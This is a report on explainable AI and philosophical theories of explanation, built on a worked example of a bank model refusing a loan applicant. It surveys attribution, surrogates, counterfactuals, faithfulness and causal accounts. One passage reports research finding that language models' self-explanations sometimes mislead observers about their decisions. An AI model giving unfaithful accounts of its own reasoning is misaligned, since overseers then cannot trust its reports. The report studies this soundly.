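# Explanation, Understanding and Causation in Explainable AI

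## What is explainable AI, and what is it meant to explain?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why AI systems produce the outputs they do. XAI methods may produce a sentence that gives a loan applicant a reason for a refusal, a table of scores for the factors behind a diagnosis, a photograph with the influential pixels highlighted, or a small model that imitates a large one. Developers use these to find faults, and regulators use them to look for discrimination. People subject to a decision may want them to contest it or to get a better answer next time.

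Researchers were trying to make AI systems explain their conclusions before the term "explainable AI" existed. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reached conclusions by applying rules that people had written by hand, and MYCIN, a research system for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a particular diagnosis. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that such lists did not give users what they needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not by itself a sufficient explanation. Machine learning then replaced the hand-written rules with numbers that no person had chosen, so there were no longer any such rules to list.

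DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). Eleven teams developed explanation methods and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues think the field is misconceived, but they credit DARPA with bringing the explanation of already trained models into the mainstream (*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, 2026). The European Union's data protection regulation, adopted in 2016, added a legal motive, since many people read it as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

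### Trained models and opacity

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose the form of the function and a measure of error, called the loss. With squared loss, for instance, a model that outputs 0.7 for a borrower who repaid (coded as 1) has a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. A training algorithm then changes the parameters step by step to reduce the average loss over many past examples. In a neural network, the function consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through another, usually nonlinear, function. Most of the parameters are these weights, and a large language model has billions of them.

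A neural network's weights explain little on their own, even to someone who can read them all. Zednik gives two reasons in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019). The parameters interact nonlinearly, so what one contributes depends on the others. And the useful things a network has learned, such as a representation of an abstract property of its inputs, often do not correspond to any single parameter. Size adds to the difficulty, since one prediction can involve millions of multiplications, as Molnar notes in *Methods Overview* (2025), a chapter of a widely used textbook.

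Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of opacity that full access does not remove. A developer may not know which patterns in the world the trained function encodes (prediction opacity), and may not understand how training arrived at that function (learning opacity). Explainable AI has dealt mostly with the trained function. VandeHei and Allen report in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that even the people who build the leading AI systems admit they do not fully understand them.

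The same model can be opaque to one person and clear enough for another. Zednik starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity for computer simulations: a system is opaque to a person if, at a given time, that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain what the system did. An engineer repairing a model needs to know about its internal variables, whereas a clerk entering applications needs to know what the fields mean and which output to pass on.

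In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the character and scale of machine learning itself. Disclosing how a system works would end the secrecy, but explainable AI is concerned with the difficulty that remains after disclosure. From here on, "opacity" means only that some group of people cannot follow a system's workings, even if its code and parameters are open to them.

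### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model computes

score = 2 × income + savings + 10 × postcode

with income and savings in thousands, and postcode equal to 1 for a favoured area and 0 for any other. It approves at 100. Sara has an income of 40, savings of 10 and a postcode of 0. Her score is 80 + 10 + 0 = 90, and the model refuses her.

Almost no real system is this simple, but the simplicity lets us check any proposed explanation against the formula. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls such a formula simulatable, meaning that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A weighted sum with ten thousand terms would not be simulatable. Lipton concludes that linear models and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a large one may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

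An explanation can cover a single decision or the model as a whole. Sara probably wants to know why she was refused. She fell ten points short, and an income of 45, savings of 20 or a favoured postcode would each have been enough on its own. An auditor may care little about Sara's case and want to know what the model takes into account, how much weight each factor has, and whether a good address can make up for a lack of ten thousand in savings, which it can. Telling Sara that an income of 45 would have been enough is truthful, but it reveals nothing about how the model treats savings.

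An economist might instead want to know who repays loans and why. That is a question about borrowers, whereas the formula describes only the model. The weight of 10 on postcode could be there because people in favoured areas have steadier jobs, because the bank's past lending was skewed, or by an accident of the training data. Lipton gives a real case in which a credit rating can rise without any improvement in the borrower's ability to repay. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, and with it their rating, by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before.

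Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. The three explananda here (this refusal, the model, and the world the model predicts) call for different evidence. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, sorts the field's questions in much the same way, into questions about data, models and decisions. In this scheme, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, observes that "explanation" in machine learning usually refers to how a model works rather than how the world works. Readers who miss this distinction will mistake a report on the bank's formula for a finding about borrowers.

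### The families of methods

The most direct approach is to train a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum with few terms. DARPA's programme assumed that more accurate models tend to be harder to explain, and illustrated this with a graph that ranked deep learning highest for accuracy and lowest for explainability. Rudin objects that the graph was not based on data, and finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models when the inputs are meaningful variables in a table. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, takes more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest about as well. This is strong evidence for loans and bail, but it does not extend easily to language, since nobody has a short rule list that can do what a language model does.

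If a model is opaque, one can fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The surrogate can cover all inputs or only those close to a particular input. The best-known local method, LIME, generates inputs similar to the one in question, records the opaque model's outputs for them, and fits a simple model to the results. A weighted sum fitted to the bank's scores for applicants similar to Sara would recover the weights 2, 1 and 10, because the bank's formula is itself a weighted sum. If the formula were more complicated, the weights would hold only for inputs close to hers. LIME and the methods that follow give post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the model has been trained.

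Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 15, and half of all applicants live in favoured areas. The average score is then 100 + 15 + 5 = 120, and Sara's score is 30 lower. Her income accounts for 2 × (40 − 50) = −20 of the difference, her savings for −5 and her postcode for −5. Molnar points out that for a linear model these contributions are exactly the Shapley values, a way of dividing a total among contributors that comes from game theory. The popular method SHAP estimates Shapley values for any kind of model. For images, feature attribution produces a saliency map, which marks the pixels that mattered most.

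A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, Sara would have got the loan if her income had been 45. Finding such an explanation requires only the ability to run the model on altered inputs, not access to the formula. Counterfactual explanations suit people who want to do something about a decision.

Other researchers work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the parts inside a neural network and work out how they jointly produce its behaviour, much as one might reverse-engineer a machine. Researchers dispute how much of a network's inner workings a person can read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped to establish the picture of networks as tangled black boxes, said that most neurons are readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagreed, as IBTimes UK reported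 in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

One can also ask a language model to explain its own answer, but this self-explanation comes from the system whose reliability is in question. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined 18 models on tasks such as predicting heart disease from a patient's record. They had other models predict each model's answers on similar cases, with and without seeing its explanation. The explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction. But in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the further concern that asking for an explanation may itself alter the decision.

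### "Explainable" and "interpretable"

Writers on these methods disagree about what to call them. Rudin calls a model interpretable if people can follow its form, and uses "explainable" machine learning to mean building a second model to account for an opaque first one. Practitioners often use the words differently. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its internals. By that definition, a researcher who dissects an opaque network is working on interpretability, even though Rudin would call the network uninterpretable. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) distinguishes the two words but states that it will use them interchangeably. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent, ten years after Lipton complained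 that papers called models interpretable without defining the word.

From here on, "explainable AI" refers to the whole field, including all the families of methods above. An "interpretable" model is one that the people concerned can follow without a separate explanatory procedure. This report keeps the established name "mechanistic interpretability". Calling something "an explanation" means only that somebody offers it as one. Whether it explains anything depends on what explanation is, and philosophers have several theories about that.

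### Seeing and setting

Many of these methods change an input and observe the output, and their results look like findings about causes. Judging whether they are requires distinguishing correlation from the effect of changing something. A causal model makes this distinction exact. In the standard form, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it consists of variables, equations stating how some variables depend on others, and a probability distribution over the variables that the equations leave unexplained.

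Suppose that, among the bank's applicants, income and savings both depend on years in work:

income = 20 + 2 × years

savings = years

Sara has worked ten years, which gives her an income of 40 and savings of 10. The bank's formula is the equation for the score. The equations run in one direction, so changing her years of work changes her income, but changing her income does not change her years of work.

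Applicants outside the favoured areas whose income is 44 have worked twelve years, so they have savings of 12 and score 88 + 12 = 100. The model approves them all. Sara would be wrong to infer from this that four thousand more in income would have got her the loan. Setting her income to 44 from outside would not give her two more years in work or the savings that go with them, so her score would be 88 + 10 = 98 and the model would still refuse her.

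Setting a variable in this way is an intervention. We replace the equation for income with "income = 44" and leave the other equations alone. Pearl writes this as do(income = 44). The probability of approval given do(income = 44) can differ, as it does here, from the probability of approval given an observed income of 44. The calculation for Sara in particular is counterfactual and takes an extra step. Before intervening, we infer from her record the facts that the equations leave open (ten years in work). We then make the intervention and compute the result.

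The example combines two causal systems, and people know much more about the first than the second. The first is the bank's program. Its owner can change any input field and rerun it, so experiments are easy and exact. The second is the applicants' working lives, and the equations for income and savings are hypotheses about them. If a raise would also let Sara save more, then the equation for savings and the answer of 98 are both wrong.

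Karimi argues that the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for answering the field's questions. Much of this follows from Karimi's definition of a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model's prediction. How much of such a model a person needs remains an open question.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. The fact that an explanation is convincing is no evidence that it is faithful. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe how several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

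A surrogate model can reproduce another model's outputs without explaining them. Suppose everyone the bank's model refuses happens to rent their home, and everyone it approves owns one. The surrogate "refuse renters" then matches the model's decision on every applicant, although the model has no input for renting. Rudin thinks something similar happened with COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race even if the original uses only age and criminal history. Because COMPAS is secret, Rudin says only that it may well not depend on race beyond those correlations.

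Researchers now measure faithfulness in ways that treat such cases differently. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses interventions. It inserts a piece of text into the input and requires the explanation to mention that text if and only if it changes the decision. Mayne and colleagues instead measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers on similar cases, which they draw from real data to keep them realistic. But features that are correlated in real data mostly stay correlated from one case to the next, so "Refuse renters" would predict the model's decisions on the bank's next hundred applicants very well. An intervention would show that this explanation is unfaithful, because changing Sara from a renter to an owner leaves her score at 90.

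## What makes something an explanation?

The rule "refuse renters" predicts the bank's decisions but does not explain them. Philosophers of science have long tried to say what such a rule lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that most of their theories assume a set of claims can be true, accurate and well supported and still explain nothing. For example, a field guide may describe a bird accurately without explaining why the species looks or behaves as it does. We can compare the theories by applying each to Sara's refusal.

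### Deduction from laws

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that an explanation is a deductive argument whose conclusion describes the explanandum, the thing to be explained. The premises, called the explanans, must be true and must include at least one law of nature without which the conclusion would not follow. For example, the law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure helps explain why a particular heated gas expanded. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be true, but only by accident, so it does not explain why a particular member is bald. Hempel never managed to say exactly what separates laws from accidental truths, and no later definition has won general acceptance.

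Sara's refusal fits the pattern if the bank's formula can stand in for a law:

The model approves an applicant if and only if 2 × income + savings + 10 × postcode is at least 100.

Sara has an income of 40, savings of 10 and a postcode of 0.

Therefore the model refuses Sara.

Hempel thought that such an argument explains an outcome by showing that it was to be expected. When only a statistical law is available, the explanans must make the outcome highly probable. If the model refuses nine in ten applicants with incomes below 45, Hempel's account can explain Sara's refusal, but it can't explain why an applicant in the remaining tenth was approved.

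Deducing a fact is not enough to explain it. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains the shadow. We can just as validly deduce the pole's height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The same is true of the bank's formula. Given a score of 90, savings of 10 and a postcode of 0, we can deduce that Sara's income is (90 − 10 − 0) / 2 = 40, but her score does not explain why she earns forty thousand.

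The direction of explanation can be reversed when what is being explained is a program's output. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman imagines an algorithm that calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows. It returns 10 because the shadow is 10 metres long, regardless of why the pole is that high.

A valid deduction can also include irrelevant premises. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, no man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and so John Jones does not get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are not why he doesn't get pregnant. Similarly, the model refuses every renter who scores below 100, and Sara is a renter who scores below 100. It follows that the model refuses Sara, but her being a renter plays no part in the refusal.

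### Relevant factors and causal processes

Salmon's first remedy, in 1971, was to give up the idea that explanations are arguments. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). To explain an outcome, one divides the class into groups until no relevant factor can divide them further, gives the probability of the outcome in the whole class and in each group, and says which group the case belongs to. Suppose the bank's model refuses 40 per cent of all applicants. It refuses everyone who scores below 100 and nobody else, and Sara scored below 100. Once we know her score, the fact that she rents doesn't change the probability of refusal, so it is not part of the explanation, just as the pills are not for men. Salmon did not require the outcome to be probable, so unlikely events can also have explanations.

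But in one case from the previous section, the model refuses only renters and approves only homeowners. Dividing applicants by housing then gives the same probabilities as dividing them by score, and once we know that somebody rents, the score adds nothing. We therefore cannot use statistical relevance to determine whether the model uses housing or the score. More generally, if A causes B and B causes C, the three can have exactly the same pattern of statistical relevance as when B causes both A and C.

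By 1984 Salmon had come to hold that explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark, as a scuffed baseball keeps its scuff while it moves. A shadow is not a causal process, because a distortion in its outline lasts only as long as something keeps distorting it. Two causal processes interact when they meet and change each other, as colliding billiard balls do. On this account the flagpole explains its shadow and not the reverse, because light travels past the pole to the ground and nothing travels from the shadow to the pole.

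We would apply Salmon's theory to Sara's case by following electrical signals from a keyboard through a processor to a screen. The signals that encode her name pass through the same machine as those that encode her income, so a complete record of them would not, by itself, show that her income mattered and her name did not.

### Unification

Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that science explains by deriving many facts across a whole body of knowledge from few patterns of argument. A pattern consists of sentences with blanks, instructions for filling the blanks, and a note of which sentences are premises and which are conclusions. A set of patterns unifies knowledge better if it yields more kinds of conclusion, contains fewer patterns, and has stricter instructions for filling the blanks. Newton's laws unify knowledge very well because the same few premises yield the paths of planets and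 projectiles and the rise of the tides.

Kitcher answers the flagpole problem by arguing that we can already derive the heights of poles from how people made them, whether or not the sun is shining, so a second pattern that starts from shadows would gain us nothing. In the bank example, the three-line argument about Sara becomes a pattern that covers every applicant if we replace her name and numbers with blanks, which only an applicant's actual data may fill. This pattern does well on economy and strictness but badly on range, because it yields only this bank's decisions.

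### Do neural networks already have explanations?

Sara's model is a single line of arithmetic, but Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a neural network can be explained in the same way. Their example is an 18-layer network that assesses breast tissue density from mammograms. When it was used at Massachusetts General Hospital, its four-category density ratings matched expert assessments 90 per cent of the time. To explain one of its classifications, we list the network's architecture, all its weights and the numerical values of the image, and add the rule that the system returns the most probable class. The classification follows deductively from these premises.

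The list would be enormous, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that it would still be an explanation. If we replace one law in a valid argument with ten laws that jointly entail it, the argument remains valid. Likewise, a causal explanation can include more processes, or a mechanistic one more parts, and still be an explanation. They conclude that adding complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable, and call this the indefeasibility thesis. Added complexity does make the phenomenon harder to understand. On their view, the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is really between accuracy and understandability, and many demands for explanations are demands for explanations that people can follow.

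The argument shows that anyone with the weights and the image can derive a network's output, so the output is not mysterious in the way an unexplained disease is. But meeting Hempel's conditions is not enough to make the derivation an explanation, because deducing a pole's height from its shadow also meets them and does not explain the height. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, would also reject the premise that an explanation need not be graspable, because citing the entire history of an output explains nothing when nobody could take it in.

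Kitcher's unification theory gives a different result even if we ignore what people can grasp. Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts the indefeasibility thesis for the theories that Erasmus and colleagues discuss, but notes that they omit unification. If each weight of the mammogram network is a premise, the derivation has a huge number of premises and yields conclusions only about breast tissue, so it unifies almost nothing. Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation which unifies less is a worse explanation but still an explanation. They add that unification belongs to theories, not single derivations, and that AI research reuses methods such as gradient descent across very different networks. Researchers do reuse methods this way, but that does not shorten the derivation of any one network's output.

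Freeborn observes in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that both sides treat all networks alike. Freeborn discusses networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. Such a network first memorises the sums it has seen and does no better than chance on the rest. If training continues long enough, with a penalty on large weights, the network can switch to one procedure that works for every pair of numbers. On a 12-hour clock, a single pattern would then replace up to 144 separate ones. So how well we can unify a network's outputs depends partly on what it has learned. But even after the switch, the network only does clock arithmetic, so Prasetya's complaint about range still applies.

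In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues against treating a network like a natural phenomenon. The thesis that every output has an explanation is trivial if an explanation is whatever actually produced the output, known or unknown. If an explanation is instead a true text that somebody can give, Páez thinks the thesis is false, for several reasons.

One objection is that a model's weights are not laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and ruled out any statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts. Páez takes a description of a trained model to be such a list. This seems right as a reading of Hempel, since the bank's formula describes only one program. Yet the formula also applies to applicants who will never exist, which no list of past cases does. Many sciences also explain things without strict laws. Biologists still explain inheritance using Mendel's principle that each of two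 gene variants has an even chance of ending up in a reproductive cell, even though it has known exceptions.

Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different sets of weights give equivalent models. This is a good objection to inferring the weights from a model's behaviour, but it is weak when a developer can read the weights and rerun the calculation.

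Páez's argument about causation is more damaging. In Salmon's theory, causal processes transmit physical quantities such as energy, whereas the "signals" between a network's nodes are numbers, so Páez says that calling them causal processes is only an analogy. The computer's circuits do contain causal processes, but the philosopher Juan Durán has argued that these do not determine the computational result, since each run of the same algorithm can use different physical elements. The objection applies to Erasmus and colleagues because they used Salmon's theory to describe the nodes, but it does not apply to every theory of causation. Páez says that a counterfactual theory such as Woodward's would have suited networks better.

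Durán's wider analysis is harsher. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) reports Durán's view that scientific explanations have a precise structure, meant to give a comprehensive understanding of the world, and that current explainable AI does not produce genuine explanations. That standard suits the economist who wants to know why people repay loans. But Sara is asking about one decision by one program, and an answer could be genuine without adding to anyone's understanding of the world. Mattioli and colleagues also find that AI moved from deduction, as in MYCIN's rules, to statistical models of explanation, as philosophy had done before it. If so, Salmon's difficulty with statistical relevance should worry anyone who explains a model by recording which inputs go with which outputs.

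### Woodward: what would have changed the outcome?

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) starts from the idea that causes are handles: one can change the effect by changing them. Woodward needs a precise notion of an intervention for this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions. An intervention on X with respect to Y must

1. be the only thing that determines the value of X;
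2. not affect Y by any route that bypasses X;
3. not itself have a cause that affects Y by a route that bypasses X;
4. leave Y's other causes as they are, except for any on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

A clerk might test the bank's model by typing a higher number into the income field. If the clerk also corrects the postcode, the test breaks the second condition. If the clerk raises incomes only for applicants from favoured areas, the test breaks the third, because the clerk is choosing applicants by postcode, which separately adds ten points.

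Woodward defines X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y or its probability distribution while further interventions hold all the other variables in V fixed at some values. Suppose V contains an applicant's years in work, income, savings, postcode and score. Income is a direct cause of the score because, with savings held at 10 and postcode at 0, changing income from 40 to 45 moves the score from 90 to 100. Years in work are not a direct cause, because changing them doesn't change the score once income, savings and postcode are fixed. They affect the score through income and savings when those are free to vary. If we left income and savings out of V, years in work would become a direct cause, so whether a cause is direct depends on which variables we include.

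The definition uses causal words to define causation, so it cannot reduce causes to something else. It is still informative, because we can check whether something is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. It also classifies some cases differently from rival theories. For Woodward, a gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of the plant's death, since watering would have saved it. It would not be a cause under a theory that requires a continuous physical process from cause to effect. Sara's lack of a favoured postcode is a cause of the same sort as the gardener's failure. The definition also gets the direction of causation right for the flagpole, since a longer pole would cast a longer shadow, but extending the shadow with a piece of cardboard would not change the pole.

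Woodward defines a minimal explanation as follows. The explanandum is that a variable Y has the value y. The explanans consists of a generalization G, which relates changes in a variable (or set of variables) X to changes in Y, and a statement that X in fact has the value x. The explanans explains the explanandum if and only if

1. both are true, or approximately true;
2. according to G, Y has the value y under an intervention that sets X to x;
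3. at least one intervention would change X from x to some other value x′, and G correctly gives the value y′, different from y, that Y would then have.

G need not be a law of nature or cover every case. "For applicants with savings of 10 and no favoured postcode, the model approves if and only if income is at least 45" meets all three conditions for Sara, although it covers only a small part of the bank's formula. "Refuse renters" fails the third condition because it wrongly predicts that Sara would be approved if she owned her home.

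A complete listing of a network's weights meets Woodward's minimal definition of an explanation, provided that some change to the input would change the output. Erasmus and colleagues could therefore have reached their conclusion from that definition, without calling anything a law. They set Woodward's account aside because they took it to require explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying". Woodward does care about depth, but he uses it to rank explanations that already meet the minimal conditions.

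### Buijsman's version for opaque models

Buijsman adapts this definition to a model b that returns b(X₁) for an input X₁. An explanation of that output is a generalization G with

G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± δ

where δ is a margin of error that we choose. There must also be at least one other input X₂ with

G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± δ and b(X₂) ≠ b(X₁).

G must match the model closely enough on the actual input and on at least one input where the model's output is different. The causes here are the model's inputs, whatever role they play in the world.

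Read literally, the formula is too permissive in two ways. Sara scores 90. Suppose another applicant scores 94 and the margin δ is 5. "Every applicant scores 92" is within that margin of both scores, although it implies that nothing about an applicant affects the score. We can exclude such cases by requiring the two outputs to differ by more than 2δ.

The other gap is that the definition doesn't say how X₂ may differ from X₁. Suppose the application form had a field for renting, which the model multiplied by zero. "Refuse renters" would match the model on Sara and on some approved owner with an income of 60, so it would pass. Woodward's third condition rules this out, because changing the renting field alone leaves Sara refused. X₂ should therefore differ from X₁ only in the variables that G mentions. This is presumably the intended reading, since Buijsman offers the definition as an application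 of Woodward's.

### Four products put to the test

Suppose an image model correctly labels a photograph "tench", a kind of fish, and a saliency map highlights the fingers of the person holding it. The map does not show what the model would return if the fingers were gone, or if they held a different fish. It fails Buijsman's test because it provides neither a generalization nor a second output. The map is still a useful clue. Anglers like to pose with tench, so most training photographs of the fish include a hand, and a viewer who works this out has supplied the missing generalization and has the beginnings of an explanation.

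A list of classified examples isn't an explanation either. Buijsman compares it to listing every robin anyone has seen when a child asks why a bird is a robin, when "because it has a red breast" would do. If Sara saw a list of all the applicants the bank has refused, she would learn what the model did but not why it refused them. A complete table of possible inputs with both kinds of output does qualify, because Buijsman accepts that it counts as a generalization, however unhelpful it is. The minimal definition therefore cannot capture everything we dislike about lists, and we need a theory of what makes one explanation better than another to account for the rest.

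Many people would call a lone counterfactual, such as "with an income of 45, Sara would have got the loan", an explanation. Buijsman says that it explains only because it suggests a rule, and compares two counterfactuals about a baseball that breaks a window. "It would not have broken if the ball had been slower" sounds explanatory because we know that glass withstands gentle knocks. "It would not have broken if the Earth had been much heavier" is also true, since the ball would have dropped before reaching the window, but it is baffling until someone mentions gravity. So a lone counterfactual is not itself an explanation, though it may lead a listener to one. The listener may also guess the wrong rule. Sara, for example, might reasonably conclude that the bank looks only at income.

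An experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) gives this some support. People who saw two contrasting examples for each piece of advice from an insulin-dosing system were no better than people who saw no explanation at naming the factor that mattered or predicting the system's behaviour. People who saw a rule were better at naming the factor but no better at predicting, possibly because each rule applied to a single decision.

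A decision rule meets the definition if it covers both outcomes. For applicants with Sara's savings and postcode, "Approve if income is at least 45, otherwise refuse" is enough. A decision tree nearly always qualifies, since its branches lead to different outputs. "Refuse anyone with an income of at most 40, savings of at most 10 and no favoured postcode" is true of the bank's model but fails because it doesn't cover anyone else. The method LORE comes close. It gives one rule for the actual decision, such as a refusal for a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and separate rules for changes that would reverse it, such as an income above 900. These rules don't determine the decision at an income of 850. Buijsman therefore denies that LORE fully meets the definition, although a reader might be able to build a suitable rule from its output.

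### Is all explanation causal?

Suppose the people who repay their loans are those with either a high income or a favoured postcode, but not both. A bank trains a weighted sum on its records, and some of the model's decisions are wrong however often the bank retrains it. Why do the errors persist?

Let a = 1 for a high income and b = 1 for a favoured postcode, with 0 otherwise. The model approves when w₁a + w₂b ≥ t. Approving people with only a high income requires w₁ ≥ t, approving people with only a favoured postcode requires w₂ ≥ t, and refusing people with neither requires t > 0. But then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t > t, so the model also approves people with both, and no choice of weights gets all four groups right.

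This proof explains the failure without citing any event that caused it. More data, longer training or different starting weights would have made no difference. But the proof still answers a question about what would have been different, since a network with a layer of neurons between input and output can represent the pattern. This is a reason to keep Woodward's emphasis on such questions while allowing the dependence to be mathematical.

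Räz argues that many of the most interesting questions about machine learning call for explanations of this non-causal kind. Networks often have so many parameters that one would expect them to memorise their training data and fail on anything new, yet many do well on new data. This is a statistical fact about many networks, and Räz expects its explanation to be at least partly statistical, though no satisfactory one existed when Räz wrote. Another puzzle is why training, which improves a network by small local steps, so rarely gets stuck at a poor solution. Mathematicians have proved that it cannot get stuck for some simple linear networks, but these proofs don't cover the deep, nonlinear networks used in practice.

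Räz describes such proofs as how-possibly explanations, which show how the behaviour could come about but not that it does come about that way in real systems. Another example is the theorem that a neural network of a suitable form can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs as closely as one likes. It guarantees that good weights exist, but not that training will find them. Impossibility proofs do not have this weakness, because if no weights can produce the required outputs, no training procedure will find any. The proof about the bank's weighted sum therefore explains the actual failure.

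As Páez notes, Buijsman has more recently argued that we should think of explanations of machine learning models in non-causal terms, because the models are mathematical objects. In Sara's case there are two things to explain. The first is why the formula gives 90 for an income of 40, savings of 10 and a postcode of 0, which is a fact of arithmetic and has no cause. The second is why the bank turned Sara down, which is an event. It happened because somebody entered those numbers into a running program, and it would not have happened if they had entered an income of 45.

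## Does the right explanation depend on who is asking?

"Why did the bank refuse Sara?" can express more than one question. Sara may want to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, or why it refused her but approved her neighbour. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express different why-questions in different contexts.

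### Contrasts and relevance

For van Fraassen, a why-question has three parts:

- a topic, which is the fact that needs explaining;
- a contrast class, which is a set of alternatives that includes the topic;
- a relevance relation, which determines what kind of thing counts as a reason.

Someone who answers "because A" claims that the topic is true, that the other members of the contrast class are false, and that A is true and relevant in the required way.

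Sara's two questions have the same topic but different contrast classes. In "why refused rather than approved?", the alternative is that the model approves Sara. One good answer is that she lives outside the favoured areas, since a favoured postcode would have raised her score from 90 to 100. In "why refused when her neighbour was approved?", the alternative is that the model refuses the neighbour. Suppose the neighbour has the same postcode and income of 40, but savings of 25, and so scores 105. Sara's postcode no longer answers the question, because the neighbour shares it. The answer is that the neighbour has fifteen thousand more in savings.

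The relevance relation can vary even when the contrast stays the same. Van Fraassen's example is a warped conductor in a power station. One person may want to know what events led to the warping, another what standing conditions made it possible, and a third what function the warped shape serves. Similarly, someone might ask which entries on Sara's form made the difference, or what the bank hoped to achieve by including postcodes. We can use the formula to answer only the first question.

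Van Fraassen also uses context to deal with the flagpole problem. In a short story, a nobleman tells a guest that his tower casts a long shadow because it is tall. A maid later tells the guest that the nobleman chose that height so that the shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love to a woman he later killed. In her account, the shadow seems to explain the height. Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the nobleman's desire for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. This seems right. Similarly, if the bank set its threshold at 100 to refuse 40 per cent of applicants, that target explains the threshold, and the later refusals do not.

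Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object more generally that the theory risks letting anything explain anything. Without limits on the relevance relation, we could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules this relation out, but that helps little when people agree on the facts and dispute whether they explain the outcome. The bank could adopt correlation with refusal as its standard of relevance, and "because she rents" would then count as an answer. We need a standard that the bank cannot choose for itself, such as Woodward's requirement that changing the cited factor would change the outcome.

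Any theory of explanation can accept that people's interests determine what they want explained. The controversial claim is that interests also determine whether an answer explains a fully specified explanandum. Sara's case supports only the first claim. Once she has chosen a contrast and asked which inputs made the difference, the bank's formula determines which answers are correct, and the same answers would be correct for anyone else who asked the same question.

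### What people expect of an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four main conclusions.

People ask for explanations with an alternative in mind, which Miller calls the foil. In an invented dialogue, a user asks a program why it labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs where beetles have six. The user then asks why it didn't choose octopus, since an octopus also has eight, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. The bank's model is limited in the same way. It can only approve or refuse, so nothing in the formula explains why Sara wasn't offered a smaller loan, which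 depends on the people who designed the lending process.

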